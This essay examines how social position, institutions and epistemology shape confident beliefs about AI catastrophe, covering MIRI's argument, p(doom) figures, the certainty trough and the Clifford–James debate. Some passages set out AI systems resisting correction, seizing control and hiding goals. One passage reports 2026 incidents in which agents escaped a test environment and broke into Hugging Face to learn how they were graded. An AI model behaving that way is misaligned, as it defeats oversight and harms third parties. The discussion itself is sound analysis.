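# How social conditions shape confident beliefs about AI risk

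## What is claimed about AI catastrophe, and what has the evidence left open?

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence. Informed people disagree about how likely it is, many of them with great confidence. Some call it nearly certain unless governments intervene, while others put its probability at practically zero. They have access to much the same papers and news, so the evidence alone cannot explain their disagreement. To explain the rest, sociologists and philosophers of belief look at whom people work with, what they stand to lose, and whose judgement they trust. These explanations are easy to misuse against an opponent, and using them fairly requires a clear account of what each side claims and how far the evidence supports it.

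The worry about control starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building systems that can do any intellectual work a person can do. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the question for two decades, sets out the argument. Progress would probably not stop at the human level, so "superintelligence", AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, could follow soon after. A system that can complete long and difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles, much as a chess program keeps playing to win. Developers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, so its goals may only resemble the ones they intended. For almost any goal, a shutdown would get in the way and more resources would help.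 A capable enough system with the wrong goal would then have reason to resist correction and compete with people for control, even without malice or consciousness.

### Three confident positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, accept every step of this argument and draw the strongest conclusion. They write in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Much of their case relies on analogy. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream. They argue that training a system to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange goals that show only in new surroundings. They also expect engineers to get only one attempt, because tests on a system too weak to kill everyone would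 be a poor guide to one that could, just as tests on Earth are a poor guide to whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and thought its thesis unproven. He first asks how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its makers intend, and points out that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop the process, run a test and change course. He then asks whether a misaligned system would win, since intelligence is not the same as power and the system would have to get past security teams, laboratories and other AI systems. Finally, he asks what will happen first. If capabilities grow step by step, each generation of AI might help make the next one safer, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break, which Kraus does not find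 well supported. The available evidence on these questions leaves room for competent people to hold widely different probabilities. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treated the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and objected that its story is unfalsifiable.

Yann LeCun, by contrast, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now leads the company AMI Labs. He is unworried mainly because he thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, a view he repeated in Paris in September (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). In Seoul a month later, he added that AI advances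 gradually and in many fields at once, so no system could suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean).

Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan thinks something like human-level general AI may already exist, but he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. He told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he does not rule extinction out.

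In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They contrast this view with the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not imply a small impact. People often read the view as dismissive, which is only partly right, and in the later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* the two wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their substantive claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that outside controls suffice even if a system's own goals are wrong.

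Several executives at AI companies take a third position, that the danger is real but developers can bring the technology through it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and concluded that there is a 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him and compares him with an engineer who offers the public a bridge on those odds. In a podcast remark quoted in DT Next's *AI hype*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he expects the arrival of self-improving AI to be "hugely positive". Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is more guarded. In a late 2026 post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that people could lose control of superintelligence,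 and that he strongly believes a good future is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its default path. These executives' confidence is less about the size of the risk than about their industry's ability to handle it, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### What a stated p(doom) refers to

Researchers in the field share their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI catastrophe, and their estimates span nearly the whole scale. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with LeCun's, which is effectively zero. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reproduce more estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The list also includes an entry for superforecasters, generalist forecasters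 selected for their accuracy on short-range questions.

| Who | Stated figure | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Extinction, if governments make no aggressive response soon | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Above 50% | "The existential threat", no date | MIRI |
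| Geoffrey Hinton, another occasion | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | MIRI |
| A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team | 10–90% | "p(doom)", no definition | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 5–50% | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
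| Superforecasters | 0.38% | "p(doom)", no definition | Growiec and Prettner |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "p(doom)", no definition | Growiec and Prettner |

The differences in the third column make these estimates hard to compare. Legg's range assumes that human-level AI has arrived, whereas Hinton's 10% includes the chance that it does not arrive in time. MIRI's figure assumes weak policy. A civilisation-scale disaster that most people survive might count towards Amodei's number but would not count towards Legg's. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, appears twice with figures that differ by a factor of five, and it is hard to say whether he changed his mind or answered a different question. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call such numbers guesses, and pooling many guesses does not solve the problem. In March 2026, the mean estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting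 site, was 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. But Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that forecasters there can safely bet on survival, because nobody would be left to collect points if humanity did not survive.

Even two identical figures for the same event can hide a disagreement about nearly everything else. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people), *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that goals which began well go wrong later and resist correction. Then

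p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Someone who puts all four terms at one half gets about 19%. Someone who is sure that the technology will arrive, and sets the other three terms at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, gets just under 20%. If it became certain that transformative AI is coming, the first person's estimate would double to 37.5%, while the second's would stay the same. The two economists chose these component values as illustrations, and nobody has asked the experts for theirs.

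### Credence, resilience and outspokenness

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The less new evidence would change it, the more resilient it is. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, and researchers are about to test whether a model that seems to have unlearned a harmful goal has only learned to hide it. If it has, Ana will raise her credence to 50% and Ben will raise his to 12%. They would give the same answer in a survey today, even though Ben's credence is much more resilient to this evidence than Ana's.

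Probability theory requires that Ana's possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average to her present 10%. She can therefore give the bad result a chance of at most one in five, and if she gives it one in ten, a good result should lower her credence to about 5.6%. If bad news would raise her credence but good news wouldn't lower it, her reasoning is flawed. Ben's steadiness is harder to judge from outside. He may have already weighed dozens of similar experiments, in which case one more should hardly change his view, or he may have stopped paying attention.

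People's credence in AI catastrophe can be higher or lower than their public statements suggest. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans have "a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" and that someone has to say what is happening. If he is right about his colleagues, some quiet researchers have high credences. He and Soares also suspect that some executives spoke of the end of the world because it sounded visionary in their circles, without expecting it the way one expects traffic when crossing a street.

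### What the events of 2026 bear on

By late 2026 there was a good deal of new evidence, and both camps said it supported their view. It helps to ask which step of the argument each piece bears on.

Results on capability bear on whether very powerful AI is coming. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Anthropic reported that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May; *Is This the Singularity?* mentions both. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat what people have written. LeCun, in his Seoul remarks, now makes an exception for mathematics and software. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such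 as cybersecurity. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, says that events have refuted, or soon will refute, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as well. None of this undermines Kaplan's scepticism, because he never based it on AI being weak.

Other evidence comes from cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, acted without authorisation. In the best-known case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded. *Is This the Singularity?* cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

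Nobody can now maintain that agents stay within their instructions or that developers reliably contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The companies' failure to do so should also worry anyone who trusts them to manage far stronger systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so the risk may still be manageable if developers try harder.

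Commentators disagree about whether the incidents point towards catastrophe. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blames leaky test environments. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two self-described proponents of technological progress, objects that every prominent incident arose in training or testing, that OpenAI had switched off its commercial safeguards for the July evaluation, and that training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating. The last point is also consistent with the alarmed view, which expects training to reward the wrong things. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which fits their view that trouble becomes visible early and on a small scale. Before the incidents, MIRI had explained such clumsiness differently, predicting that the first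 systems to cross a dangerous threshold would be bad at the new skill and that observers would wrongly conclude the behaviour was harmless.

Clumsy early incidents do little to settle the dispute, because both of these views predict them. Evidence on whether unauthorised behaviour becomes rarer or only better hidden as systems improve, and on whether public alarm changes what companies do, would be more informative. On the second point, events in 2026 went slightly against the pessimists. In the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the authorities attribute an AI's cyberattacks to human hackers and hardly anyone reacts. The real incidents were recognised as the work of AI agents and provoked a fierce reaction, though Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether it will change the companies' conduct. None of this establishes the probability of catastrophe, and someone who puts it at 5% and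 someone who puts it at 60% could both have followed the year's events carefully.

### Motivated and socially selected belief

When the evidence leaves this much open, people start to explain why others believe what they do. Jordan says the young staff who resign from AI companies in alarm live in a world where talk of doom is commonplace, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous. LeCun says "an enormous superiority complex" lies behind the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute company leaders' calm to optimism, money and habituation to risk. These explanations conflate two mechanisms.

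Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence with a bias toward what one wants to be true or needs to believe, usually without noticing. An engineer whose savings are in company shares may read a safety report looking for reasons to relax. She believes what she says, so she is not lying. She may also be right, because if the report is reassuring, a careful reader with no shares would reach the same conclusion.

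A belief is socially selected when it is common in a group because of who joins, stays, is hired or is heard, and not because members found evidence for it. This can happen even if nobody's reasoning is biased. In a hostile but clear example, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people already worried in 2015 that aligning superintelligence might be truly difficult, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." If they are right, every founder could have thought the matter through honestly, and the founders would still have agreed with one another because people who had concluded otherwise stayed away. An organisation that attracts only alarmed people would be unanimous in the opposite view for the same reason. In both cases, the number of members who share a belief mostly reflects who joined, and an outsider would have to examine their arguments to learn whether they are good.

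## How do sociologists explain beliefs that go beyond the evidence?

Sociologists of knowledge study how social life shapes what people believe. They developed their main theories by studying party politics, mathematics, nuclear missiles and environmental campaigns, so applying those theories to AI takes some care.

### Social position and the symmetry principle

In 1920s Germany, political parties routinely dismissed one another's views as ideology. Karl Mannheim (1936), in *Ideology and Utopia*, distinguished two versions of this accusation. In the "particular" version, an opponent obscures certain facts, perhaps deliberately, because it suits him. In the "total" version, his whole way of thinking, including his sense of what the problem is, comes from his position in society. One of Mannheim's examples was the government official who turns every political conflict into a question of administration.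 The official does this sincerely, because his work has taught him to look for a missing rule and he often finds one.

Mannheim applied this to everyone, including the person making the accusation. In *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930), a critique of Mannheim, the philosopher Max Horkheimer described Mannheim's aim as turning the "intellectual armament of a party" into a history of thought that stood above parties. Mannheim thought each position reveals part of the truth, but he did not conclude that all views are equally good. He thought intellectuals with weak ties to any class could combine these partial truths.

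On this theory, an engineer who spends her days repairing faulty models will tend to see a dangerous AI as one more fault to repair. A regulator will see a gap in the rules, and a philosopher used to worst cases will ask whether any repair could hold. But everyone occupies many positions at once, and after learning what a person believes, it is easy to pick the one that fits. Yann LeCun worked under Geoffrey Hinton as a young researcher, shared the Turing Award with him, and like him spent years at a large technology company. Yet Hinton is now one of the best-known people raising the alarm about AI, while LeCun has "zero concerns".

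Mannheim also made an exception for the natural sciences. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim's Sociology of Political Knowledge*, he contrasted them with political knowledge, which he thought could not be separated from interest and motivation. David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, removed the exception. The four rules of his Strong Programme, which Timur quotes in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, are that sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain both true and false beliefs, use the same types of cause for both (the symmetry principle), and be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way. Bloor was opposing philosophers such as Imre Lakatos, who used logic and evidence to explain sound science and left only the mistakes for sociologists to explain.

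Bloor tested his approach on mathematics, where social causes seem least likely to matter. *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991) discusses the ancient proof that no fraction equals the square root of two. Modern students learn from it that the root is an irrational number. Greek mathematicians, who thought of numbers as collections of units, concluded from the same proof that the root was not a number at all. The conclusion depends on a convention about what numbers are. According to Bloor (1998) in *Sociology of knowledge*, reasoning and experience are necessary for scientific knowledge but not sufficient, and conventions and institutions supply the rest.

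Conventions also settle how closely theory and evidence have to match. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) takes an example from the historian Thomas Kuhn, in which a textbook prints a predicted value of 1.414 beside a measured value of 1.418. Students learn from such tables what their profession accepts as reasonable agreement, and they have no outside standard to check it against. Karin Knorr Cetina uses the term "epistemic culture" for the shared practices by which a community produces claims and decides which to accept. Her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* compares particle physicists, who work in huge teams and devote much of their effort to the errors of their detectors, with molecular biologists, who work in small laboratories and tend to vary a failed procedure until it works.

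People who argue about AI catastrophe come from several epistemic cultures. Many machine-learning researchers want benchmark results, while some philosophers and forum writers give considerable weight to thought experiments. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied AI safety as its own epistemic culture. People in the debate have no equivalent of Kuhn's table for judging how closely an incident like the Hugging Face break-in must resemble the predicted catastrophe before it counts as evidence for the prediction.

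Under the symmetry principle, sociologists must not look for social causes only when they explain beliefs they disagree with. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) breaks this rule. It calls AI risk an "inconvenient truth", looks for the root causes of people's refusal to accept it, and draws parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism. LeCun breaks the rule from the opposite position when he attributes warnings about AI to a superiority complex. Anyone who attributes an executive's calm about AI risk to the shares he owns should also ask what a safety researcher's salary and reputation depend on.

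Critics accuse Bloor of relativism, arguing that if he thinks true and false beliefs have the same kinds of cause, he must think them equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he replies that they misread his call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, which presupposes a difference between the two. He does call himself a relativist, but by this he means that no knowledge is absolute (certain, complete and safe from revision), and he rejects the idea that anything goes.

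A related charge is that the Strong Programme refutes itself, because if social causes make beliefs false, then the sociologists' own beliefs are false too. Bloor replies that causes need not distort beliefs, and cites research in which a certain level of anxiety and hunger helped people learn. Timur thinks this reply misses a better objection from the philosopher Robert Nola, who argues that anyone who says a claim is true only relative to a culture is making a claim about that culture that is meant to be true without qualification. Timur accepts this as an argument against relativism about truth, but points out that one can explain sociologists' beliefs by social causes without being a relativist about truth. One only has to treat what caused a belief as a separate question from whether it is true.

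A more practical weakness is that Bloor's argument about disagreement overlooks differences in the evidence people have seen. He allows for causes other than social ones, but he has also argued that nature cannot explain why people disagree, since they all live in the same natural world. An engineer who has watched a model conceal what it was doing has seen something that a reader of press releases has not, and that may be why they disagree. A fair explanation of beliefs about AI has to include what each person has seen, along with their employer and friends.

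### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people who build a technology will trust it most and those who know nothing about it will be afraid. MacKenzie had studied at Edinburgh in the early years of the Strong Programme, and later interviewed people who worked on the guidance of American nuclear missiles. He was a member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament at the time, but he said in *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018) that such interviews require a researcher to see the world as the people he studies see it.

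In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie examines how anyone could know how accurate a missile would be in a nuclear war. The United States fired its test missiles from California across the Pacific, but in a war its missiles would have flown over the Arctic. Engineers had to use the Pacific tests to calculate accuracy on the Arctic route, and the answer depended on assumptions about gravity, the guidance instruments and the tests themselves. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's question of whether anyone who digs deep enough will reach "a solid foundation of technical fact".

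MacKenzie summed up his answer in a curve that plots people's uncertainty against their distance from where the knowledge is produced. The engineers who design the instruments and analyse the test flights are closest, and their uncertainty is fairly high because they know how many judgements went into each accuracy figure. The curve then falls to its lowest point, the certainty trough, among people who are committed to the programme but only use its figures, such as the officers who plan around the missile. They trust the institution and seldom see the assumptions. Uncertainty rises again among people further away who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. In 1964, for example, the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who supported manned bombers, publicly doubted that missiles would perform as promised.

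Harry Collins's phrase "distance lends enchantment" came from his interviews with physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. Around 1970 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them, and other groups then built detectors and found none. The physicists knew that a detector might find nothing because there were no waves or because it was a bad detector, and that they couldn't tell which without already knowing whether there were waves to detect. Scientists in other fields, and later the public, heard the outcome without these difficulties, so it seemed more certain to them than to the physicists who had done the work.

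Collins and MacKenzie agree that the people who produce knowledge doubt it more than the people who rely on it. Collins thinks certainty keeps growing with distance from where the knowledge is produced, while MacKenzie thinks loyalty also matters, and that hostile outsiders are full of doubt at any distance. Neither account does much to explain the beliefs of members of the public who have no loyalty either way and have barely heard of the technology.

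Applied to AI, both theories predict that the people who train and test models are less certain about them than the executives, investors and business customers who rely on the results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses both ideas to interpret a survey of AI researchers. But the prediction depends on who counts as a maker. Many people who publish machine-learning papers have never trained a frontier model, and many employees of frontier companies work on sales or data centres.

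Even AI developers understand their models less well than guidance engineers understand gyroscopes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that developers have only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision rather than another, or how its capabilities arise from its internal mathematics. They know the training process first-hand, but much of what they know about the finished model comes from observing its behaviour, which an outside tester could also do. No one has yet built a superintelligent system, so everyone who predicts how one would behave is extrapolating.

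Promoters and outsiders are no easier to identify. Dario Amodei is a promoter because he runs a company that sells AI, but he also helped develop such systems as a researcher. LeCun resembles the supporters of manned bombers because he distrusts large language models and leads a company working on an alternative, but he could also count as a maker because he ran AI research at Meta. Eliezer Yudkowsky has thought about superintelligence for decades but does not build frontier models, and he strongly opposes the companies that do. The curve seems to predict that he would be very uncertain, but he is close to certain of catastrophe.

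The puzzle is smaller once it is clear which claim a person is certain about. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the companies' assurances that they can control what they build, as MacKenzie would expect of a hostile outsider. But he is more confident than many promoters that AI will become extremely powerful. In this respect, alarmed critics of AI differ from critics of the missile programme, who thought the technology would not work. A fair test would therefore have to ask everyone about the same specific claim, such as whether a given safety method will keep a given system under control, and decide beforehand which group each person belongs to.

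MacKenzie's curve is a sketch with no units on either axis, and its shape doesn't show what causes the pattern. Social selection alone could produce the pattern, since engineers who lose confidence in their company may resign and become outsiders.

### Choosing which dangers to fear

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky were more interested in what people worry about than in how certain they are. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they argue that every group faces far more dangers than it can attend to, so it has to choose which ones to focus on. The Lele, whom Douglas had studied in Central Africa, suffered from many tropical diseases but paid special attention to lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on wrongdoing, often by a powerful elder. Douglas and Wildavsky thought these dangers were real, and that focusing on them helped the Lele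 hold one another to account.

Their main case was the American environmental movement of the 1970s. A voluntary campaign group with few ranks and little pay cannot order its members to stay, and members who value equality resent strong leaders. A common threat from big business or big government helps hold such a group together. The threat works best if it is hidden, irreversible and shared by all, because then nobody can decently propose a compromise. People in hierarchies such as government agencies prefer to focus on dangers that experts can manage by procedure, and they fear disorder. People who compete in markets tend to see risk as opportunity and to fear limits on their freedom to trade.

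The theory fits the AI debate almost too well. The three types it predicts are all easy to find: loosely organised movements that fear extinction, large laboratories that regard the danger as serious but manageable through tests and thresholds, and entrepreneurs who worry most about regulation.

Douglas and Wildavsky's theory fits any outcome if the analyst chooses a group's label after learning what the group believes. Anthropic has managers, ranks and written safety procedures, so they could call it a hierarchy to explain why it treats the danger as manageable. It also competes for customers, so if it had denied the danger, they could have explained that by calling it a market organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a president and paid staff, which one wouldn't expect of an egalitarian group held together by a common enemy.

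A proper test would classify organisations by their ranks, pay and rules of membership before looking at their views on AI. Survey researchers have tried something similar with individuals, asking about equality, authority and competition and then about various risks. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that people's answers to the first set of questions explained only a small part of the differences in their answers about risk. But these surveys tested people's outlooks, while Douglas and Wildavsky's argument was about the organisations people belong to.

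This explanation also has a gap, because showing that a fear is useful to a group does not explain how its members came to have it. In *How Institutions Think* (1986), Douglas accepted that such an explanation needs a feedback loop in which a belief's effects help to keep it going. In an AI campaign group, for example, vivid warnings might bring in volunteers and donations, while people who find the warnings overdone drift away. Researchers could look for this pattern in membership and funding records. They could also study companies, where staff records might show whether employees who call the risk unmanageable are more likely to leave. Including companies would respond to critics' complaint that Douglas and Wildavsky had examined environmentalists much more sceptically than industry.

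### Promises, warnings and money

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future affect the present. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), summarising work by Mads Borup and colleagues, says that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Harro van Lente, who studied such promises in the early 1990s, described how they turn into obligations. Moore's law, for example, began as a forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers then planned around it because each expected its rivals to keep to that schedule.

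Similarly, in the sociologist Robert Merton's example, depositors who believe a bank is unsound withdraw their money and bring it down. Bloor points out that a sound bank also depends on belief, because it stays solvent only while depositors trust it. Merton, who used self-fulfilling prophecies to explain things he disapproved of, overlooked this. If hype helps explain why some AI projects fail, it may also help explain why others succeed.

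*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) combines a history of the field since 1955 with interviews in which 25 AI specialists in the UK discussed the period from 2017 to 2019. The interviewees acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is. They worried that hype would harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. But many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win over investors and secure funds. Some were "romantics" who wanted to advance AI as a science, while others treated hype as an opportunity and tailored their proposals to whatever the government was funding.

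A promise can therefore change what researchers work on even when they only half believe it, and a grant application is poor evidence of how strongly the applicant believes it. Galanos's interviews, which took place before the chatbot boom, do not show that anyone exaggerated the risk of catastrophe for money. Galanos blamed the utopian and dystopian images of AI on public figures who were not technical specialists, but this no longer explains the warnings, because Hinton and other leading specialists now make them too.

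The history also suggests that hype doesn't simply rise and collapse. Investors lost faith in AI during the two "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and early 1990s, but Galanos shows that work on particular applications continued, and argues that hype moves from one social group to another. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that shared fictions about future technology can revive after a decline. These fictions give investors, researchers and companies a common vision, which helps sustain what the paper calls "belief communities".

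Warnings can attract money too, because a warning that AI might overpower humanity implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI the same year. *The Compulsory Imaginary* uses Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" for a future that the people closest to a technology project with authority, claiming the right to define which futures are possible and which to avoid. A sceptic's forecast can also affect funding, since an investor who accepts LeCun's view that language models are a dead end has a reason to fund his alternative.

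Confidence has limits, which are easy to forget when investment is plentiful. Depositors' trust can keep a bank solvent, but trust cannot make an unsafe AI system safe, and the early promises of AI failed even though investors believed them. Expecting a catastrophe could bring powerful AI sooner by drawing in people who want to control it, or it could lead governments and companies to take precautions that work. If the precautions work, the people who gave the warning may appear to have been wrong.

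## When can it be reasonable to believe, or to act, before the evidence is in?

Sociology can help explain why people hold beliefs about AI catastrophe that go beyond the evidence, but it can't settle whether they are entitled to those beliefs. The classic dispute over that question began in 1877, when the English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, condemned all belief that goes beyond the evidence.

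### Clifford's rule and James's reply

Clifford holds that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He imagines a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. The owner doubts that the ship is sound, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he dwells on its many safe voyages until he sincerely believes in it. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and would hold him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. In a second story, campaigners publicly accuse members of a religion of stealing children. They are sincere too, but they never made a fair inquiry, and Clifford condemns them even if the charge later proves true.

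An AI executive who talks himself out of a safety worry is like Clifford's shipowner, and someone who announces that doom is certain without studying the objections is like his campaigners. Both break Clifford's rule, even if their beliefs turn out to be true.

The American philosopher William James thought the rule too strict. In *The Will to Believe*, he points out that people who want knowledge have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but misses every truth. Clifford puts avoiding error first, and James compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James thinks this priority comes from a fear of being fooled, and that this fear is as much a feeling as hope is.

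James argues that feeling may decide between two hypotheses only when the choice meets four conditions. It must be live, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It must be forced, meaning that there is no third option, and momentous, meaning that the stakes are high or the chance won't come again. Finally, evidence and reasoning must be unable to settle it. In such a case, he argues, leaving the question open is itself a decision and also risks missing the truth. On most scientific questions, he agrees with Clifford that people should wait for the evidence.

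AI catastrophe is plainly momentous. It is less clear whether evidence can settle the question. James had in mind questions that evidence by its nature cannot decide, and researchers can at least test some steps of the argument, such as whether a model hides a goal. Whether the hypothesis is live depends on the person. Extinction by AI seems to be a dead hypothesis for Yann LeCun, and survival after superintelligence seems nearly dead for Eliezer Yudkowsky. James thought hypotheses are often dead to us because of earlier influences, including "the circumpressure of our caste and set". Sociologists of knowledge later argued something similar.

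The choice fails the remaining condition, that it be forced, because people don't have to either believe or disbelieve. James considered the religious choice forced because he treated belief as all or nothing and supposed that believers gain something from faith itself that doubters lose. A person with a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe loses nothing comparable by stopping short of full belief. She can still change jobs, donate money or vote for stricter rules.

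Actions differ from beliefs because a choice between doing something now and not doing it is always forced, as a set of Princeton course notes on *The Will to Believe* points out. For example, a government either requires a safety test before a company releases its next model or lets the release go ahead without one. James's argument therefore suits decisions about AI better than beliefs about it. He might have accepted this, since he wrote in a note that the whole defence of religious faith "hinges upon action". In *Practical Considerations and Evidence In James's Permission To Believe*, Holley (2014) reads him in a similar way, as allowing that evidence too weak for a purely theoretical question may be good enough when someone urgently has to decide.

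James had a second argument, which Magnus (2020) separates from the one about risking error. Some beliefs, like depositors' trust in their bank, help make themselves true. James says a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before the others join in. If the passengers all trusted one another, nobody would try to rob trains. An agreement between AI companies to slow down might fail for the same reason, and trust in the agreement could help it succeed.

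### One right credence or several?

Even if people can hold intermediate credences, they still have to choose one. The uniqueness thesis is the view that a given body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. Permissivists think that at least some evidence allows several. Two people who have the same evidence and put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% and 60% may both be responding to it correctly if permissivism is true, but not if uniqueness is.

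The best argument for permissivism is that it is hard to see what would make one exact number correct. Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) gives the example of the claim that all ravens are black. If the uniqueness thesis is true, there must be an exact number of observed black ravens, perhaps 28, at which it becomes rational to believe the claim. General principles, such as preferring the best explanation, seem far too coarse to pick out that number. They seem equally unable to determine whether someone should put the probability of AI catastrophe at 7% or 8%.

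Defenders of uniqueness can reply that reasonable people who disagree usually have different evidence. Schoenfield doubts that this explains why palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, since they share their evidence in books and papers. The explanation is more plausible for disagreements about AI, because companies keep many of their test results private.

The philosopher Roger White gives a stronger argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence permits both the belief that AI will cause a catastrophe and the belief that it won't. One pill produces the first belief and another pill produces the second. A permissivist seems to have no reason to study the evidence rather than swallow a pill at random, because she will end up with a rational belief either way.

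Schoenfield answers that people have epistemic standards, ways of weighing evidence that they trust to lead them to the truth. A random pill might give the permissivist a belief that her standards reject, or change her standards to ones she now trusts less, so she has a good reason to read the research instead. Schoenfield admits that people can't defend their own standards without relying on them, but thinks this is just as true of those who believe in uniqueness. Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that the appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz examines the related idea that people may rationally differ in how they balance James's two aims. Someone who minds missing a truth more than making an error would draw stronger conclusions from the same papers.

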